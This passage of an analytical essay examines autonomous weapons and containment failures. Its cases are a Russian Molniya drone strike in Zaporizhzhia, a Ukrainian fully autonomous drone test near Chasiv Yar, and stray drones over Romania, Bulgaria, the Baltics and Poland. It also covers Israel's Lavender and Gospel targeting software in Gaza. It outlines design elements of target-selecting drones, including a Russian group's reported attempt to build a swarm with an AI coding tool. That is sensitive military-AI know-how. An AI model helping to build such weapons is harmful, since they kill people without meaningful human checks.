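The investigators found a camera on each drone but no antennas. The lack of antennas practically rules out a pilot flying by radio. It doesn't show that software chose the target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either.

They also found Jetson Orin modules, small computers that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a late-2026 study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian technology site AIN, indicates that navigating by camera takes only a computer the size of a credit card, which some Molniyas already carry. A Jetson Orin is powerful enough to detect and classify possible targets as well. Its presence therefore suggests that the drone did more than navigate, although a Jetson Orin can also be used for navigation alone.

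Ukrainian officials said that the module was not encrypted, so they could see the stored terrain images and examine code that showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. Only the code can show whether the drone picks its own targets or flies to a point on a map, and Kramer cites only Ukrainian officials for what it contains. They may well be right, but Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia uses killer robots with Western chips.

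It is also uncertain how much of the data came from the drone that killed the three people. Kramer writes of the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" and says the forensic team examined wreckage from the deadly strike as well as from others. A Norwegian summary, Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), says the chips the Ukrainians analysed came from drones that had not exploded, but the fatal drone did explode. Meduza also points out that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other drones. The claim that the fatal drone chose its own target may therefore rest partly on its resemblance to the drones that landed intact.

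Outsiders confirmed only part of this account. Nvidia agreed that the photographs showed a Jetson Orin, which it called a consumer product "sold to students, developers and startups". It said it does not sell the module in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher who studied Ukraine's AI-guided drones, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She said the strike would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon more modestly as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

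### The choice of target and the crash

Two things may have gone wrong in Zaporizhzhia, with different causes. The first is that the drone was looking for a propane tank at a civilian gas station. If the Ukrainian account is right, the software worked as intended, searching for what its developers had trained it to find at the place its crew had selected. In that case the people who gave it that job are to blame, and a pilot with the same orders would have attacked the same tanks.

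The second is the crash, which killed three people. The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, reports that the drone hit a building near the gas station after failing to get round it. A drone without any AI, flying to the gas station's coordinates, could have hit the same building.

A pilot watching live video might have avoided the building, or turned away on seeing people in the street, though some Russian pilots attack civilians on purpose. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Drones to Target Civilians in Alarming Development* (2025) describes how a drone in Kherson followed a 23-year-old woman on her bicycle for nearly 300 metres, then dropped a munition that wounded her.

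Nobody has established whether the Molniya had already locked onto a tank when it crashed. If it had, the two faults may be connected, because software that only tracks tanks would not steer a drone around a building in its path. In that case, the software's narrowness would have contributed to the deaths. If the drone was still navigating by its stored images, the target-picking software had nothing to do with the crash.

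The small number of deaths is poor evidence of containment in either case. If the drone had worked as its makers intended, it would have struck a propane tank at a gas station in a city, and the explosion might have killed more people than the crash did.

### The Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, described the earlier attack at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), it took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew to the front in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". They cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human approval. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*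 (2026), which summarizes the New Scientist article, describes them as set to destroy anything in a given area.

Kokhanovskyy said of the drones, "Everything it sees will be killed," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The drones sent back no video. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

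This is thin evidence. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for the deaths, and that he sells drone technology. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. The deaths are an inference from what the pilots saw afterwards, and something else could have killed the soldiers in a place as heavily contested as Chasiv Yar. The result also shows little about how well the software worked, because all ten drones might have dived at the truck, or most of them might have crashed in a field.

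The lack of a record also makes misconduct hard to detect. Small Wars Journal points out that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators cannot easily check whether an attack was lawful. If one of the quadcopters had killed a man who was trying to surrender, the pilots who came later would have seen only a dead soldier. Flying without a radio link protects such a drone from jamming, but it also removes the best evidence of what the drone did. The absence of known misconduct is therefore even weaker evidence that none occurred than it is for drones with a video link.

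Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test showed drones do better with a human involved. That is possible, since the ten drones accounted for only two soldiers and a truck, a weak result for a weapon that was supposed to kill everything in sight. But the company may have stopped simply because Ukraine had rules against such weapons.

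### Ukraine's rule on human approval

Published accounts of the Ukrainian rule differ. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine "prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of target interception". Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage. UNITED24 Media writes that the defence ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages.

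The first version is wrong as stated. Ukraine uses terminal guidance, in which AI steers the drone in the final stage of an attack, on thousands of drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes one of the ministry's trials, in which drones from seven companies had to fly 2 km, acquire a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. In the same announcement, the ministry says that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike".

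The rule and the practice are consistent if the rule covers only the decision to attack and lets software steer. Ukraine's newest interceptors also divide the work this way. In hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, says the technology automates 95% of an interception, but the operator still selects the target.

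On this reading, the test near Chasiv Yar would break the current rule, because nobody verified anything after launch. It is unclear whether the rule already applied in 2024, or how firm it is now. UNITED24 Media reports the ministry's rules but says in the same article that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Officials at Kokhanovskyy's press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Fedorov, by then out of office, told The New York Times that Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Those tests seem to break the ministry's rules, unless it makes an exception for experiments. No deaths from them have been reported.

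Small Wars Journal also reports Ukraine's official position that it does not field systems capable of selecting and attacking targets without human involvement. The Azov officer's description of the Hornet contradicts this, since it says the drone can do both and only the corps' own policy keeps an operator in charge. In October 2026, Radio Svoboda published a report by Мартищенко headlined *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, struck it, now without an operator"). The soldier quoted in it describes a less autonomous system, in which the AI detects a target from a kilometre away, before the pilot does, and puts a square on it. That could still leave the decision with the pilot.

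Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that such a decision is worth much. He told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators nearly always come under pressure to defer to the machine. His objection is much stronger for a pilot who has half a second to accept a square the software has already drawn than for one who has found a tank on the video feed and marks it.

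### A bounded search area

A Hornet is typically out of its operator's control for a few seconds, but nobody could control or recall the Molniyas and the quadcopters for the whole flight, or for all of it after they cut their links. The drones kept to their task, but this did little to protect bystanders. The quadcopters' task was to attack anything they found, so almost nothing they did in the search area could have violated it. Any protection bystanders had must have come from decisions people made before launch, above all about where the drones would search.

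There is a serious case that confining the drones to a chosen area and time is a real limit. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill only what they found "in this particular area". A commander can choose a stretch of front that civilians have left and send the drones when no friendly troops are there. Armies already accept this kind of limit for artillery, even though a shell cannot distinguish between targets. Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to carry AI for this reason. A drone that searches a field and attacks two soldiers does less damage than a barrage that covers the whole field.

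Confining drones to a set area protects only the people outside it. Inside, a drone set to destroy anything will also attack any wounded soldier, medic, person with raised hands, or old man who refused to leave his house. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish between people who may be attacked and people who may not. A boundary does that only if everyone inside it is a lawful target and remains one until the attack ends.

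A little arithmetic shows when the boundary helps. Suppose that an army sends *n* drones to search an area of *A* square kilometres, that *ρ* people per square kilometre are there during the search, and that one warhead can kill at most *k* people. The number of deaths inside the area, *H*, then satisfies

$$H \le \min(\rho A,\; nk).$$

The drones cannot kill more people than are in the search area, or more than their warheads can reach. If ten drones can each kill up to three people, their warheads could kill thirty. But if they search an area of 2 km² with five people per square kilometre, only ten people are there, so the boundary of the area limits deaths to ten. In a city with 2,000 people per square kilometre, the same size of area would hold 4,000 people, and the number of drones would limit deaths to thirty. A thousand drones could kill up to 3,000.

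Neither ceiling depends on the software being narrow, because people choose the area and decide how many drones to buy. The Chasiv Yar test covered a small area and used few drones, which is enough to explain why it did so little damage. In Zaporizhzhia, the crew drew the area around a gas station in a city. A boundary also depends on the drone flying where it should, and this one exploded before it reached the tanks.

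A narrow list of targets can also help protect civilians. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* argues that armoured vehicles and howitzers are easy for a drone to recognise because they look so different from anything else it is likely to see. A drone that attacked only those would spare most civilians. But soldiers on both sides often travel to the front in civilian vehicles, which a drone could hardly identify as military unless it saw people in uniform get in. An army that wants to hit those vehicles has to put civilian vehicles on the list. The list in Zaporizhzhia was extremely narrow, but it apparently consisted of objects such as propane tanks.

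Mistakes matter less to the attacker than to the people nearby. AIN argues that even a 25% error rate would not deter an army, because the weapons are cheap and numerous enough to make up for it. If each error meant attacking the wrong target, a thousand drones would do so 250 times.

### Earlier Russian models and newer ones

The idea of a Russian drone that picks its own targets dates back at least to the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022, WIRED reported that the maker of the KUB-BLA, a small drone that dives into its target and explodes, claimed the drone could identify targets with AI. A reply from the think tank CSIS, *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, was sceptical.

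A stronger candidate is the V2U, which carries a 2.9 kg warhead and takes off from a catapult. In Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov estimates that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 of them a day in May 2025, and training their AI in the process. That would be 900 to 1,500 a month. If even a small share of them chose their own targets, there were undocumented cases before the strike in Zaporizhzhia, the first documented one. But Ukrainian military intelligence has also indicated that a pilot can fly the V2U like an ordinary FPV drone, so finding a V2U in the wreckage isn't enough to tell whether a pilot or the drone's software chose the target.

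The parts are easy to get. Bondar's April 2026 CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, identifies 705 AI-relevant components and finds that American firms supplied about 57% of the processors, despite sanctions and export controls. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin, a computer the size of a credit card, in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. The computer's markings gave a production date of March 2025, long after the main restrictions took effect. The hardware has also shrunk. The unit that matches terrain images on Russia's older Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg, according to AIN, and the Jetson Orin does the same job with AI software.

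Russia had no leading general-purpose model when it developed drones that choose their own targets. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) argues that Russia got ahead in autonomous weapons because it invested in narrow uses of AI while it fell behind on large models. If so, rules that are stricter for more general models, or for models built with more computation, would have missed almost all of this work.

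General-purpose models can help people build narrow weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had stopped a group in Russia from using its coding tool to develop a swarm of autonomous FPV drones. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that the developers used captured battlefield footage to train a classifier that sorted targets into friendly and enemy, with Russian equipment on the friendly list. A small onboard language model would choose whether to attack, observe or return to base. The design let the drones select their own targets, including a class called "person", and detonate without human approval.

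There is no report that the swarm flew in combat. The group's members seem to have been freelancers, since eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to them were used only for ordinary work unrelated to weapons. They said they had money from the Russian defence ministry and a state research fund, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic blocked the accounts, whereas Nvidia has no equivalent way to cut off a module once a reseller has shipped it. But the coding tool had already saved its work in the developers' own files, which blocking the accounts did not delete.

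## Long-range drones that strayed into countries outside the war

Ukraine and Russia send drones hundreds of kilometres into each other's territory, and some come down in other countries. Most of these drones contain little or no AI, but they are the simplest test of containment because they show whether a machine that flies by itself goes only where people send it.

### How the drones navigate and lose their way

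Before launch, the crew of a long-range attack drone loads a route as a list of coordinates that ends at the target. For the next few hours, the autopilot repeatedly reads the drone's position from satellite signals, compares it with the next point on the list, and steers toward that point. Russia's Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136, works this way. So do most decoys, which are cheap drones that fly alongside the attack drones so that defenders waste missiles on them.

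If somebody jams the satellite signals, the autopilot has to estimate the drone's position from a compass and motion sensors, and the errors add up. A steady, uncorrected crosswind of 5 m/s would push the drone 18 km off course in an hour.

Spoofing is harder to detect, because the autopilot still receives a position and may have no reason to switch to its backup. Suppose that the target is at position *T*, the drone is really at *x*, and the false signal adds an error *e*. The autopilot steers until the position it reads matches the target's:

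$$x + e = T, \quad \text{so} \quad x = T - e.$$

If the false signal puts the drone 40 km east of its true position, the drone ends up 40 km west of its target. On a route near a border, that may be in another country. The spoofers don't need to know the drone's target.

Usually nobody can call back a drone that has strayed. Radio control needs a fairly clear line of sight, and a drone flying at 100 m drops below the horizon of a 30 m mast after about 55 km. A satellite terminal can carry a link much further, as on the modified Hornets, but it makes the drone more expensive. Without a link, the crew may not know that the drone has strayed, and only the air defences of the country it enters can stop it.

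### Accidents in Romania and Bulgaria

At about 2 a.m. on 29 May 2026, a Russian Geran-2 drone hit the roof of an apartment block in Galați, a Romanian city on the Danube near the Ukrainian border. According to Marica, in *Ukraine war*, the drone's entire explosive charge went off and started a fire in a tenth-floor apartment. Two people suffered minor injuries and about 70 had to leave the building. Russian drones had already crossed the border or fallen on Romanian soil in more than three dozen cases, according to ACLED's *What does Russia's drone hit mean for Romania and NATO?*, but this was the first to hurt anyone.

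Russia launched 232 drones at Ukraine that night. A Romanian general, Gheorghe Maxim, said the crash "is not an attack from Russia against Romania", as quoted in Associated Press' *Russian drone launched against Ukraine crashes in Romania, injuring 2* (2026). President Nicușor Dan called it an assault and said there was no doubt who was responsible. The two statements are compatible, since a country that sends explosive drones at targets next to a border is responsible for the ones that miss. It is unclear whether jamming, damage from Ukrainian air defences or a technical fault sent this drone across the border.

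Romania had two F-16s and a helicopter in the air, with permission to fire. But the drone crashed four minutes after crossing the border, which the army considered too little time to shoot it down, according to ACLED. At a typical speed of 180 km/h, a Geran-2 covers only 12 km in that time. Shooting a drone down over a city can also drop its explosives on another building.

A drone exploded just after 5 a.m. on 8 August 2026 in a field about 100 m inside Bulgaria. Prime Minister Rumen Radev said that nobody had detected it over either Romania or Bulgaria, according to Associated Press' *Bulgaria's PM says drone explodes near gas pipeline close to Romanian border* (2026). The site was about 200 m from a Romanian compressor station on the Trans-Balkan gas pipeline and about a kilometre from a Bulgarian one. There were no casualties or damage to buildings.

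Bulgaria's foreign ministry said the drone was "most likely a Maya decoy drone used by the Ukrainian armed forces" (The Sofia Globe, *Bulgaria’s Foreign Minister holds talks with Ukrainian ambassador over drone incident*, 2026). The defence minister judged from the force of the blast that it had carried a significant amount of explosives, but saw no reason to think anyone had sent it to Bulgaria deliberately. Kyiv said it had not deliberately targeted Bulgaria. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) found it unclear why a decoy was carrying explosives. Six days after the blast, Bulgaria was still waiting for an explanation from Ukraine, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, which cited Bulgaria's news agency.

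Chance could explain an explosion so close to a compressor station more easily than it may seem, because there are many power plants, fuel depots, schools and other places where a nearby explosion would have looked just as suspicious.

### The Baltic states and the dispute over spoofing

During 2026, Ukraine repeatedly attacked ports and oil facilities in north-western Russia, close to Estonia and Latvia. In March, drones came down in all three Baltic states, and one hit a power plant's chimney. On 7 May, two drones flew into Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot in Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. They damaged four empty storage tanks and left about 30 square metres smouldering. No one was injured, but the defence minister lost his job over the incident (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*).

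Nobody disputes that Ukraine launched the drones. Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that they were aimed at targets in Russia and said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them. Höller calls Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses this tactic. But it is still only the word of a government that has good reason to blame Russia for damage Ukrainian drones did to a friendly country.

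"Deliberately diverted" could mean that the Russians pushed the drones away from a port, wherever they ended up, or that they steered them into Latvia on purpose. Any defender would do the first, and spoofing makes it fairly easy. To steer them into Latvia, the Russians would probably have to track the drones and adjust the false signal as they flew. That is possible, but Sybiha's statement alone doesn't show that it happened.

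NATO fighters shot down a stray drone near the Latvian town of Balvi, and the Latvian armed forces again blamed Russian electronic warfare, Radio Svoboda reported. One night in November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states while Ukraine was attacking the Russian port of Ust-Luga, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). One of the alerts covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people. Nobody reported injuries, but NATO jets twice failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

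### Suspicions of a deliberate incursion into Poland

The case for a deliberate incursion is strongest in Poland. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, at least 19 Russian drones crossed the border, according to PCh24.pl's *Zeszłoroczny atak dronów niewyjaśniony. Prokuratura umorzyła śledztwo* (2026) ("Last year's drone attack unexplained. Prosecutors drop the investigation"). Polish authorities soon put the number at 21, while Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) ("30 drones flew into Poland in September 2025. Who directed the raid?") reports more than 30. Most were Gerbera decoys and carried no explosives.

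Many people suspected that Russia was testing NATO's response, partly because of the number of drones. If each drone independently had a 1 in 200 chance of straying by accident and Russia launched 400 in a night, two would stray on average, and twenty would be almost impossible. But one spoofing transmitter can mislead every drone that passes it, so accidental strays can also come in groups.

The distance is also suspicious, since searchers found debris almost 300 km from Poland's eastern border. But a drone flying towards western Ukraine might lose its position, miss its target and continue west until it ran out of fuel. Investigators also found Polish SIM cards in some of the drones, which suggests that somebody had prepared them to use Polish mobile networks, although a Polish card can also work in Ukraine through roaming. Many of the drones were unarmed, which fits either explanation,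 because decoys accompany ordinary attacks and would also suit a government that wanted to test air defences without killing anyone.

Military prosecutors in Lublin established where the drones had taken off, but closed their investigation in October 2026 because they could not identify the person responsible. Most of the file is secret, including the reasons for the decision, according to h.ua's *Польща закрила справу щодо масового вторгнення російських дронів у вересні 2025 року* (2026) ("Poland closes the case on the mass incursion of Russian drones in September 2025"). It is reasonable to think the incursion was more likely deliberate than not, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

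### Ways to keep the drones on course

Visual navigation should reduce straying, because spoofing has no effect on a camera. Some Ukrainian drones use it to cross the belt of jamming along the Russian border, which shows that it can work. But there seems to be no published comparison of how often drones with and without it end up in the wrong country.

The many drones that strayed in 2026 are only weak evidence against visual navigation, since it is rarely clear which kind of navigation a stray drone used. But the method can fail over open water, where a camera has no landmarks to match, or when cloud, darkness or fresh snow hides them. If the camera and the satellite receiver give different positions, the software still has to rely on one of them.

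Better navigation wouldn't necessarily reduce incidents, either, because the expected number of strays also depends on how many drones are launched. If visual navigation halved the share that go astray while an army tripled its launches, the expected number of strays would rise by half.

A cruder safeguard is to make a lost drone destroy itself. Ukraine and Romania began to discuss this after a Ukrainian naval drone, an unmanned boat full of explosives, blew up in the Romanian port of Constanța on 5 June 2026, injuring no one. Ukraine later confirmed that it had lost control of four such boats on 4 June, probably because of Russian electronic warfare (Popescu, 2026, *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*). Under the proposed protocol, Ukraine would warn Romania whenever it lost control of drones, and would program them to explode before they reached Romanian waters (Dumitrescu,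 2026, *Romania in talks with Ukraine to prevent further drone-related incidents*).

The warning helps only if the crew knows it has lost control, which is easier to tell with a remotely controlled boat than with an aircraft that never had a control link. If the self-destruct depends on satellite navigation, spoofing can keep it from triggering by making the drone appear to be well outside Romanian waters when it is already in the harbour. A timer would avoid that problem, but it could destroy a drone that was merely late.

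### What a simple autopilot can show about capable systems

By Aguirre's definitions, these drones are strong in autonomy and weak in generality and intelligence, which would put them in RT-1, the second-lowest of the five tiers. The drones at Rēzekne and Galați still strayed into Latvia and Romania, although they were about as narrow as an autonomous machine can be.

These failures are hard to classify under the task limit. As far as anyone knows, the autopilots worked as designed, steering towards a set of coordinates. But people sent the Rēzekne drones to hit something in Russia, and the drones hit something in Latvia instead. The fixed scope made the software's behaviour predictable, but its results still depended on signals that an enemy could falsify.

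This also exposes a gap in Yampolskiy's argument that developers can test narrow systems for predictable edge cases. Spoofing is one of the most predictable ways a drone can fail, and engineers have known about it for many years, but anticipating it did not prevent it.

One could fairly object that these incidents have little to do with AI, because an old cruise missile with a faulty gyroscope would also stray. The drones are good evidence that a narrow machine can escape human control, but poor evidence about how a more capable one would behave. Better software might detect that the drone was over the wrong river and turn it back. It might also make a stray drone more dangerous, because a program trained to find fuel tanks would recognise them in Latvia as readily as in Russia. The drones at Rēzekne did hit fuel tanks, though that could have been chance.

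### Why the incidents did not escalate

None of these incidents killed anyone, and much of that was luck. The tanks at Rēzekne were empty, most of the drones over Poland had no warhead, and the one in Bulgaria exploded in a field. The warhead's small size also helped in Galați, where the explosion set fire to an apartment but did not bring down the building.

The governments also chose to treat the incidents as accidents, or at least as something less than an attack. Romanian and Bulgarian officials said so within hours, before anyone could have completed an investigation. EEAS's *EU Statement on the reckless violation of the EU’s airspace by Russia* (2026) called the crash in Galați "reckless", and NV's *NATO condemns Russia after Shahed drone strikes apartment building in Romania* (2026) reports that NATO condemned Russia's "recklessness". This wording let the EU and NATO blame Russia without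 claiming that it meant to hit Romania, a claim that would have called for a stronger response.

Romania closed the Russian consulate in Constanța and asked its allies for anti-drone weapons. After the incursion into Poland, NATO set up a mission called Eastern Sentry to guard its eastern border. Ukraine had an interest in staying on good terms with the countries its drones had hit, and within days of the crash in Galați it offered to send counter-drone specialists to Romania and the Baltic states (Popescu 2026, *Ukraine to send counter-drone experts to Romania and Baltic states, Zelensky says*).

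Humans decided on each of these responses. Governments had hours or days to decide, and they knew that nobody had died. With only two people slightly injured, General Maxim could say the same day that Russia had not attacked Romania. That would have been much harder to say if the drone had killed a family on the tenth floor.

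## Target-generation software in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has used target-generation software in Gaza since October 2023. The software sorts intelligence data and proposes people or buildings to attack. It does not fly, aim or fire, whereas the drones in the previous sections flew at least part of the way with nobody in control. Officers decide whether to bomb the proposed targets, so Human Rights Watch does not class the tools as autonomous weapons.

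More than 15,000 Palestinians died in the first two months of the war, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters. The use of target-generation software in Gaza provides little evidence about machines that act alone, but much more about the human approval that is supposed to keep such software safe.

### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, such as tunnels, rocket launchers and the homes of suspected militants. According to *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), the software probably suggests a place when many intelligence reports about one militant mention it, and that place will often be his family's home. A Washington Post investigation in December 2024 quoted Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023, as saying that analysts used to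 find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. His figures don't measure how good the targets were.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which made the system of that name public, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and four of them said that it marked as many as 37,000 people. The Washington Post's sources also described a score, which they said rose if a person shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phone numbers and addresses, or appeared in Hamas files.

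Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, based on a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The training data contain some people whom the army already considers militants and many more whose status nobody has checked. The software finds traits that are more common in the first group, then ranks everyone else by how closely they match. The data include few confirmed civilians, so it is hard to tell how often the software mistakes a civilian for a militant.

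"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people the Israeli military has marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, usually the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does this, but could not confirm other technical details.

Most of the soldiers who described these systems did so anonymously, and describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. But several newsrooms have reached similar findings. *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, reports interviews with intelligence veterans who confirmed that all three tools were in wide use. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Sixteen of them described databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, including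 one code-named Lavender. This description is more modest than +972 Magazine's, although a database can also contain scores.

### From a phone record to a bombed house

Suppose that a Hamas fighter gives his old phone to his brother, a civilian. One of +972 Magazine's sources, a senior officer it calls B., said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose this way. In the first weeks of the war, the brother's name could have gone through these steps, by the officers' account:

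1. Lavender gives the brother a high score because of the phone's history. Nobody approves individual scores.
2. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target. One human decision thus covers thousands of people.
3. An officer checks the name. B. said this took about 20 seconds and consisted of making sure that the target was a man, for instance by listening to his voice. The brother is a man, so he passes.
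4. An officer enters the name in the tracking software. One source said he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.
5. When the phone reaches the family home, the software alerts a targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing.
6. Officers estimate how many civilians are inside and compare the number with a fixed limit. Two of the sources put the limit at 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.
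7. Once the strike has approval, an aircraft bombs the house, usually with an unguided bomb that destroys the whole building.

The procedure was much slower before the war. According to The Washington Post, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. At the start of the war, the army cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and some soldiers attacked without any.

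Not every unit worked as B. described. The Washington Post found that vetting took between three minutes and five hours. Some of the officers in Kingsley's investigation accepted a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing, a requirement that would probably have saved the brother. Three others said that a listing in Lavender was enough in their units.

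The count of civilians in step 6 also depended on software, and a very crude kind. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared the phone use in each with the level before the war. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

$$\text{people now} = \text{people before the war} \times \text{share of phone activity left in the sector}.$$

Sixteen members of the Malaka family lived in a house on the edge of Gaza City before the war. If a fifth of the sector's phone activity remained, the formula would estimate that three people were in the house. On 16 November 2023, 52 people were sheltering there because relatives had moved in. The phone network had failed across Gaza a few hours before an Israeli strike killed at least 42 of them, by the surviving brothers' count. The military said the strike was aimed at a tunnel. A limit of 20 civilians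 gives little protection if the estimate is so far below the actual number.

The estimates were often hours old as well. In mid-November the air force bombed a building to kill a money changer whom officers had last located seven hours earlier. He had left, and the strike killed two women. According to Kingsley, American special operations officers repeatedly warned Israel about the model, starting in November.

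### Twenty seconds for each name

If officers spent 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names, the whole list would take about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight hours a day could finish it on the third day.

The army seems to have lacked time for a proper review mainly because it wanted to bomb so quickly, rather than because there were too many names. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the army's target centre early in the war. If a third of them had spent eight hours a day vetting names, they could have given each of the 37,000 half an hour and finished in a little over three weeks. This is only a rough estimate, because the list kept changing and the soldiers had other work. B. said that commanders shouted at the officers for more targets, and that on days with too few targets the army attacked at a lower threshold.

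Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, probably weakened the checks. Human Rights Watch notes that people may keep relying on such output even when other information contradicts it, partly because a machine seems more neutral than a person. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His reasoning has some merit, but the people who set the software's threshold may also want revenge.

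Bias only partly explains the approval of the brother's name, because an unbiased officer with the same instructions would also have approved it. Officers checked more thoroughly at first, but about two weeks into the war the army approved Lavender's lists for general use. After that, the sources said, the army expected officers to treat Lavender's output much like an order.

Several approval steps help only if each can catch what the others miss. Suppose 3,700 names are wrong and three people review each one. If each reviewer independently catches half the remaining mistakes, about 460 are left. If the second and third reviewers trust the first, and the first only checks that the target is male, all the wrongly marked men remain. The Washington Post found that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so even a careful commander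 could not have known which names needed a closer look.

### What the 90% figure measures

According to +972 Magazine's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified 90% of them as linked to Hamas. If the remaining 10% error rate applied to the longest list, which had 37,000 people, 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake. The army did not attack everybody on the list, so this figure is not an estimate of how many people were killed by mistake.

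A sample of several hundred is large enough to be useful. With 300 names, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, which means between about 2,400 and 5,000 mistakes among 37,000 names. The error rate holds only for the threshold and population from which the staff drew the sample, which is a bigger problem than the margin of error.

Let *π* be the share of militants in the population, *s* the share of militants whom the software marks, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it marks. The accuracy of the list is then

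$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A lower threshold raises both *s* and *f*. Civilians greatly outnumber militants, so even a small rise in *f* adds many civilians to the list. The table shows this for a hypothetical population of a million people, 30,000 of them militants. The figures are made up, but those in the second row were chosen to produce a list of 37,000 names.

| Situation | Militants marked | Others marked | Accuracy |
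|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 18,000 | 1,940 | 90% |
| Lower threshold | 24,000 | 13,000 | 65% |
| High threshold, half the militants untraceable | 9,000 | 1,940 | 82% |
| The same, with twice as many false matches | 9,000 | 3,880 | 70% |

The last two rows represent a change in the population. An Israeli reservist told the London Review of Books that militants threw away their phones and went underground after 7 October. The war also forced hundreds of thousands of civilians to move and many to change phones. Frequent changes of phone or address were among the traits that raised a score, so a list could have become less accurate even if nobody had changed the threshold. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, warns of this kind of drift and finds no sign that the army used the results of its strikes to correct its models.

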